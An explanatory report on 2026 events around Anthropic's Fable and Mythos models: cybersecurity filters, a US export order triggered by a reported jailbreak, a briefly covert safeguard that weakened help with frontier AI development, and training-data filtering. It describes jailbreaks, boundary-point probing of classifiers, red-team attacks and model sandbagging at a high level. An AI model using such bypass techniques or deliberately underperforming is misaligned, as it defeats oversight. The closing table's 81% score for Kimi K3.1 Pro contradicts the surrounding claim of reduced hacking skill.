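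Cybersecurity blocks declined more slowly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that with Fable 5.1, in September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. According to Pogorelec, early tests of Fable 5.2 in November showed a further fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. The two cybersecurity figures probably do not measure the same thing, since the first covers only some users, so they cannot be reliably combined into a total reduction.

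Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and redirects those requests to Opus 4.8. Organisations that need the full model for such work have to apply for access to Mythos.

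## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after launching it. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

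### How the order came about

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern, not just Anthropic's. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

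Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

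The order probably had other causes besides the Amazon report. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations to receive Mythos, then added about 50 more after officials had approved the list. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

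### The letter and its legal basis

Commerce kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to sign off on them either. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler also denied acting on a phone call and said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

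Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* noted that he did not mention cybersecurity. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but the law firm knows of no precedent for using that regulation to control access by every foreign person worldwide.

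It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only answers to prompts, not its weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

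The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by training another model on many of its answers, a method called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that this argument would succeed in court. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests arguing instead that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This argument would cover dangerous answers but not Fable's help with a spreadsheet. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

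An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable and its answers are informational materials. The second is a free-speech argument that somewhat resembles those in the 1990s disputes over encryption software. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit began.

### Why a nationality rule shut out Americans

The order still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens and permanent residents, but it covered foreign nationals wherever they were. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address doesn't show whether a user in Boston is French or American. Checking passports would also have produced some errors, because lawful permanent residents hold foreign passports but are not foreign persons under the legal definition.

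Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". With more than one evening's notice, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving business customers who could vouch for their staff.

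The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could block model access for some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University said such a ban was essentially equivalent to stopping a company's AI research. Commerce exempted these employees from the ban for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

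### Who lost access

After the shutdown, most of Fable's users had to go back to an older model. The security teams that had Mythos 5 lost more, because they had been using it with fewer safeguards. Earlier that month, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 additional organisations, many of which had barely started work. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that companies were using it to find flaws and test their defences. She added that a nationality rule would cause trouble even if a host could enforce it precisely, because security companies employ people from all over the world. Half a team might be able to use the model while the other half could not see its findings.

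Parts of the US government also lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some of the agency's analysts were notified on the Friday, although the NSA may have been able to keep using earlier versions.

Allied governments had little say. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU, which lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In Britain, hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported. According to *The Telegraph*, which the article cites, Downing Street asked for an exemption, and a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one.

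The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic kept its other models running. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that about 200 firms kept access to a less restricted cyber model.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The government had good reason to worry about Mythos. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had reported in a private briefing that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from using such abilities. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

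*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the administration's account, given by David Sacks, who advises the president on technology. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. The article also cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

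Anthropic mainly argued that the Amazon researchers had not accessed the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. They had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask.

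Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its announcement does not explain how it prompted the other models. A flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists, so a rerun could make weaker models look more capable than they would be on unfamiliar code. Still, the exploit demonstration allows a fairly direct comparison, and even Haiku could produce it. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the government had evaluated comparable models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. An official had already told Axios that no other model reached the bar set by Mythos. That may well have been true, but the Amazon report concerned what people could get out of Fable.

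The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had more worrying results. The Stack quotes Xander Davies, who leads its red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses), as saying that he and a colleague needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several malicious steps in a row. This came closer to the danger Sacks described, since an attacker needs a model that can act as well as answer. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that the order was based on AISI's work.

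The government had a strong case for keeping Mythos away from most people, but a much weaker case that Amazon had shown Fable's safeguards to be inadequate. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to fix the bypass by a certain date. Officials say they tried to get a voluntary fix first, but if the deadline was 90 minutes, as Anthropic says, it left little time for one.

### Whether defenders lost more than attackers

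On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the restrictions. Over 40 people had signed by that evening. By 16 June nearly 150 had, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, and that people could do the same things with GPT-5.5, older Claude models or Kimi K2.7.

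These two arguments are in tension. If Kimi could do what Fable did in Amazon's tests, attackers gained little from the bypass, but defenders also lost little when Fable went offline, at least for that kind of work. Fable's filters blocked much security work anyway. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos said that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. The claim that defenders lost their best tools is much more convincing for Mythos 5, which could turn flaws into complete attacks and was available only to partners Anthropic had vetted.

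How much that mattered depends partly on how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading systems. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of AISI estimated on 4 June that the gap might be only five to seven months. On that estimate, attackers using open-weight models in June had roughly the capabilities that the best hosted models had between November and January, and could not yet download a model equal to the first Mythos model, which Anthropic released in April.

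Defenders with Mythos therefore had a head start of about five to seven months, and the 19-day shutdown used up some of it, probably 9% to 13% at most. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner, and others may have kept an older version. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cautions that estimates of the lag are widely cited but hard to prove, and that the gap also depends on the task. Open-weight models had come close on some cyber tests, but hosted models were still better at the hardest reasoning about exploits.

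Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told IBTimes UK that hackers were already buying American identities to reach restricted models, so a host that checked nationality would have stopped few of them. Turning the models off for everyone was cruder but harder to evade. It presumably also cut off anyone who had got into Mythos 5 without permission, as outsiders had done with an earlier Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. Attackers could still use Kimi, however, because nobody could withdraw it.

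The letter's claim about harm is based on experience rather than measurement. The security leaders interviewed by Bloomberg Government and Axios gave good reasons to expect slower patching, but neither outlet reported how many patches were delayed or how many break-ins Mythos would have prevented. A useful measure would be the number of flaws that Mythos partners confirmed and fixed each week before, during and after the shutdown. Even then, 19 days is a short period, and a flaw missed in June might not lead to an attack until months later.

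The signatories were probably right about Mythos 5, since its known users were defenders, and attackers had no open-weight equivalent. For Fable 5, the evidence suggests that the order did little harm to either defenders or attackers, and defenders lost more under the settlement.

### The settlement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a second letter seen by Axios and reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could change the list at any time. On 30 June a third letter withdrew the controls on both models.

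| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public launch | Launch for vetted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce approves listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted, with access restored to a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Talks continue on other US and foreign partners |

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the specific terms remain undisclosed. Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing them, no right to a hearing or appeal, and no protection for customers.

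Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the technique had only unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which Fable had been blocking as part of its safety margin. The government's order therefore led to a filter that is better at blocking work weaker models would do anyway, and the model that defenders got back was less useful to them. Moussouris had warned during the shutdown that any fix would have this effect on defenders.

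Researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, unless CAISI meant that the old safeguards were strong by industry standards but not strong enough for a model like Mythos.

A more useful result of the dispute may be a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, however easy it was to use. A jailbreak that reliably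 enabled long, multi-step attacks would score much higher. In June, officials and Anthropic had no such scale and argued over whether a bypass was "serious" without an agreed definition.

However, the scale will not bind Commerce. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release.

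### AISI and the later Anthropic models

The order also interrupted independent testing. Anthropic had brought in AISI before launch to help attack Fable's safeguards, and AISI's staff had found some of the most serious publicly known weaknesses. The order covered them because they worked for a foreign government. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Stack that while the ban lasted, AISI could not help Anthropic fix the vulnerabilities that worried the US government. CAISI could keep testing, but Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity.

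Lifting the controls did not fully restore the old arrangement. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI to test, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable US organisations did get access.

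British officials suspect that American companies are becoming protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration. That is possible, since Anthropic had just spent weeks negotiating over foreign access and Commerce could reimpose the controls if it disliked what the company did next. But nobody has produced evidence that Washington asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, and Anthropic has not given a reason. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with the company.

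OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, which is also evidence against the US having a general policy of shutting Britain out. Anthropic itself had given AISI an earlier Mythos model in April, so the omission of Mythos 5.1 may have been a one-off, as TNW points out.

### What an evaluator needs that a customer does not

Customers can usually wait until launch day for a model, but evaluators need it earlier, while the developer can still delay the release or change the safeguards. Evaluators also need to keep testing after release because hosts keep changing their filters. Test results for Fable 5's safeguards from early June, for example, would not have applied to the ones Anthropic switched on in July.

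An evaluator also needs the model both with and without its safeguards. If a filtered model fails to break into a test network, it may lack the skill, or the filter may have stopped it. A model that has the skill would be more dangerous if someone got past the filter or stole the weights. In April, AISI measured how well an earlier Mythos model could attack a simulated network. In June, it was attacking Fable's safeguards. Most customers don't need a version without safeguards and have no legitimate reason to attack the one that has them. After 1 September, AISI could presumably use the public Fable 5.1 like anyone else, but it would have learned little from it about the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

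Evaluators also need to repeat their tests. In the April tests, Mythos became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, an evaluator who ran the test once would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability, and one who ran it three times would still have had about a one-in-three chance of missing it. Evaluators therefore need a large allowance of computing power and an agreement that the host will not close their accounts because repeated testing looks like a sustained attack.

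Developers and governments have not settled how much of this access to provide. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI's research found that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. AISI relies on developers to volunteer their models, and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The EU has moved towards this by letting its AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them, although RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open up to a regulator. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

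## Limits on AI development help and their effect on safety research

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that secretly weakened the model's answers when it detected a request about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced large language models. Users were notified when the cybersecurity and biology filters blocked a request, but not when this safeguard took effect. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within two days, but some safety researchers were already wary of using the model, because much of their work looks like model building.

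### The safeguard and its reversal

Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention this safeguard, which appeared only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic's report on the model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten that section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original. The original listed pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare data and run the first and largest stage of training), software that spreads training over many machines, and machine learning chip design as examples of frontier development.

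Fable handed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but for these requests Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's own answers. It would do this by altering the user's prompt, adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

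The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still gives the stated reason. The company worries about speeding up other developers whose systems would be as risky as its own but might lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this danger is. Its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but a technical limit can also affect developers who ignore the terms, the ones Anthropic least wants to help. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added that, for national security reasons, Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their own chips.

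On 10 June, Anthropic reversed its policy of covert capability limits. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, and the US export order took Fable offline the next day. The covert limits were therefore in place for about three days at most, so outsiders had little time to study their effects.

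### What safety research shares with model building

An interpretability researcher typically loads an open-weight model onto one or more specialised chips, records its internal activity and trains smaller models on the recordings. Much of the code for this could also be used in work to build a better model. Safety training overlaps even more with such work, since it uses the same methods as other training and differs mainly in the behaviour it rewards. *Deep Ignorance* trained models on filtered data, which requires a pretraining pipeline, the first example on Anthropic's list.

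Evaluation has the same problem. Teams testing models for dangerous behaviour run them on thousands of tasks and score the answers, as developers do when deciding which version of a model to keep. Some evaluators also have to train models, as the *AuditBench* team did before it could test an auditor.

Anthropic described its target as narrow, and a classifier built to detect very large training runs might not have flagged most of this work. But safety researchers had no way to check, and the company's consumer terms were not reassuring. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the terms' ban on developing competing products includes training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read broadly, that could cover almost any AI research.

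### What researchers reported

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author spoke to many friends in safety research during the first day. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were "extremely hesitant to use Fable". The post gives Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, as an example. This is decent evidence that the policy discouraged some safety researchers from using the model, although it comes from one person's friends over one day.

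Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that many people on Twitter confidently claimed the true rate was well above 0.03%. They had no way to measure it, so their claims are not evidence that the safeguard weakened anyone's safety research. However, a researcher who received weakened help would have had trouble proving it.

The cases people could document involved visible fallbacks. One reader of the *Thoughts* post was switched to Opus 4.8 while examining possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper, which is close to the checking that oversight needs. The reader had also asked the model to correct the mathematics, and did not say which classifier had triggered the switch. Mowshowitz could not ask Fable about its own system card. Opus did the job well in both cases, so the loss was small. The first reader added that they would not have known about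 the switch without the notice. Silent weakening might have been equally hard to spot.

### Why a visible block has to be wider

When a filter visibly blocks prompts, people trying to get around it can tell which of their rewordings worked. AISI had recently published an automated attack that exploits this, called boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly modifies prompts according to whether the classifier flags them. The attack worked against Anthropic's classifiers. A developer needs a wider safety margin to withstand such probing.

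Anthropic explained why it chose secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that visible safeguards take time to make robust, while invisible ones can have a narrower target, so it could launch quickly "with very few false positives". After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. In its revised system card, the company dropped the 0.03% estimate and said it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

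So the silent version may well have interfered with fewer people. Mowshowitz argues that it was still worse, because far more people would worry about it. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, a silent safeguard weakens three and a visible one that is ten times as broad interrupts 30. If users of the silent version suspect that 3% of their requests were weakened, that is 300 requests, and at least 297 of those suspicions are unfounded, but the users can't tell which. The comparison depends on the 3%, which is Mowshowitz's guess, and on how bad a fallback is. Mowshowitz considers Opus 4.8 a good substitute.

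Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistakes, because they can't complain about a block they don't know happened. Anthropic has improved its other classifiers partly because people complained about harmless requests being blocked. Anthropic could also have widened the hidden safeguard without outsiders noticing.

It is doubtful that silence would have fooled the intended targets. One commenter on the *Thoughts* post predicted that Chinese developers would work out the pattern within hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen Fable's full-strength help would struggle to recognise the weakened kind. Even so, engineers can time their training software and, if Fable's version is slow, lose some time trying another model. A safety researcher looking for something that may not exist has no such test and could end up believing something false.

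### A null result from an interpretability experiment

In a hypothetical case, a researcher suspects that an open-weight model can recognise when it is being tested and might therefore behave well only during tests. The researcher asks Fable to write code that records the model's internal activity on test prompts and ordinary prompts. The code then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using only the recordings. The probe does no better than chance.

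One explanation is that the model contains no such signal, or none that a simple probe can find. Another is that Fable wrote poor code, which perhaps recorded activity from the wrong part of the model or trained the probe badly. The second explanation becomes more likely if Fable's help might have been silently weakened.

In an example with invented numbers, the researcher thinks before the experiment that there is a 50% chance the signal exists. If the signal exists, the experiment finds it 90% of the time with full-strength help and 30% of the time with weakened help. The experiment never finds a signal that isn't there.

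| What the researcher believes about Fable's help | Chance of missing a real signal | Chance the signal exists despite the null result |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 10% | 9% |
| One-in-five chance that it was weakened | 22% | 18% |
| Certainly weakened | 70% | 41% |

Anthropic's 0.03% estimate is an average over all of Fable's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with training models. A researcher who applied it to this experiment would have little reason to change the 9% figure, but the rate for interpretability code could have been much higher, and Anthropic did not publish that rate. If the fallback were visible, the researcher would know that Opus had written the code and could check it more carefully or repeat the work with another model.

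Researchers can partly protect against this problem by planting a known signal in the data and checking whether the code finds it. This is good practice anyway, since models also make mistakes when working at full capability. The check would catch much of the bad code, but it wouldn't show whether Fable had proposed a weaker experiment than it could have. Missing a real signal is especially serious in safety work, because a developer may treat "we found no sign of deception" as a reason to release a model.

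A silent safeguard would also have interfered with research on Fable itself. Safety researchers worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anyone testing the public version of Fable for sandbagging on AI research tasks might have measured Anthropic's safeguard instead. The system card lists models undermining research at other AI developers as a risk to assess, and Mowshowitz remarks on the tension between that concern and the new restrictions. Anthropic's intervention was much milder than sabotage, and its description included nothing about inserting errors, but from the outside both could look like an answer that was slightly worse than it should have been.

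### Arguments over the limit itself

Making the safeguard visible did not settle whether Anthropic should limit this kind of help at all. Mowshowitz thinks it should, at least for now, arguing that Anthropic would not have released an unrestricted Fable, so the realistic alternative was to give everyone Opus all the time. Mowshowitz also considers it legitimate for a company to stop rivals from using its product to build competing models, and suspects that Anthropic had both commercial and safety motives.

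Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was much less sympathetic. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert (2026) accepted that Anthropic was within its rights and that its visible cybersecurity and biology filters were at least consistent. To Lambert, the hidden limit looked more like an attempt to entrench the company's lead. Lambert asked why AI research requests didn't get a visible classifier like the others, and Anthropic then introduced one. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust. Lambert had written that safety depends partly on people outside the leading laboratories being able to understand and work on AI.

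Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, warned that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball later credited Anthropic with quickly correcting the mistake and accepted the remaining restrictions as crude but basically necessary.

Visibility does least to answer the objection from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. He objected that Anthropic had restricted everyone else's use of its best model for frontier research while keeping full use for itself, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Howard instead proposed barring the laboratory with the top model from using it for frontier work while allowing everyone else to do so. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

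That last step does not follow, because a rival with access to the best model could use it to overtake the leader and advance the frontier. The proposal would also help the developers with weak safeguards that Anthropic was worried about, and someone would have to verify that the leading laboratory was abstaining. But Howard was right about the imbalance. Anthropic's own staff, including its safety researchers, could keep working with the unrestricted model, while an outside group doing similar research might get Opus. In an interview quoted by Goldman, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said Fable performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models.

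How much the limit slows reckless developers depends on how much the model would have helped them. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. Withholding such help from a rival would probably have caused a modest delay, especially as the rival could use other models. By November, withholding it could have had a larger effect. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that is right, there is now a stronger reason to withhold such help from careless developers, but outside safety researchers also lose more without it.

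### The limit in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the visible form of the limit. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that covers both versions, describes the target as "a narrow set" of tasks, such as software for distributed training, chip design and kernels (low-level programs that make a chip run efficiently) for certain non-standard chips. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and Opus answers unless the user has turned switching off. The classifiers check everything the model receives, including files and search results, so training code stored in a project could trigger the limit even if a researcher's question was about something else.

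The API marks refusals under this limit "frontier_llm". Anthropic acknowledges in *Refusals and fallback* that harmless machine learning work can trigger the limit. It charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. This partly addresses probing by making each failed attempt cost money, but safety researchers also pay for false positives. Anthropic says false positives are rare in this category but does not give a rate.

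It is less clear whether Fable 5.2 still limits help with AI development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz likewise writes that Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in having more permissive safeguards, "primarily" in those two fields. Neither description rules out such a limit, and Anthropic's technical documentation on refusals lists Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2.

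Anthropic advertises no exemption for outside safety researchers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists two routes to looser safeguards, the Life Sciences Verification Program and the Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic invited applications to the same two when it announced Fable 5.2. An interpretability group would not obviously qualify for either. Anthropic does give some external evaluators versions of its models without the usual safeguards, but for testing those models rather than for using Fable to study another developer's. Researchers whose legitimate work keeps triggering the limit can report it through the "Send feedback" button.

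## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Classifiers and refusals offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can remove both. Some open-weight models rarely refuse even before users modify them. The Chinese company Moonshot released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. When AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it, it helped with exploits and offensive operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Developers of open-weight models have their best chance to limit misuse before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

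Developers filter training data before they know who will use the model, so everyone who downloads it gets a model with the same gaps in knowledge. A developer who wants to give vetted defenders the missing knowledge generally needs a second model.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered biology

A modern training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from AISI, Oxford and the non-profit EleutherAI, therefore used a two-stage filter. A simple program first searched every document for terms taken from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks and went straight into the training set. A small language model then read the rest and judged whether each one was about dangerous biology or only used some of the same words. The second stage took less than 1%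 of the computing power needed for training.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For the main stage of training, the team filtered the data for both filtered versions with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. In a shorter final stage, the team again removed everything the keyword list flagged for one version, or 9.4% of the documents. For the other, the small language model checked the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed to 5.0%.

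So nearly half of the documents the keyword list flagged in that stage were harmless by the second filter's standard. These documents are false positives too, but users never get a notice about them.

To measure dangerous knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on dual-use biology used as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

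This is the best evidence that filtering can be selective, because the team compared models that were otherwise nearly identical. But the models were small and had not been trained as assistants, and the team did not try to make them competitive with other models of their size.

How selective the filtering is also depends on what counts as unrelated knowledge. The general-knowledge test covered 53 subjects and left out all four biology subjects. A separate test of harmless biology used high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, the subjects a vaccine researcher would care about most, because they overlapped too much with the exam on dangerous knowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a filtered model remains useful to lawyers and programmers, but not that it remains useful to virologists, since much of what they know counts as dangerous on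 that exam.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the remaining 81%

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a finished base model practises tasks and learns from the results.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises how Moonshot limited the model's hacking skills. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in later exercises. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

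Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
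| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
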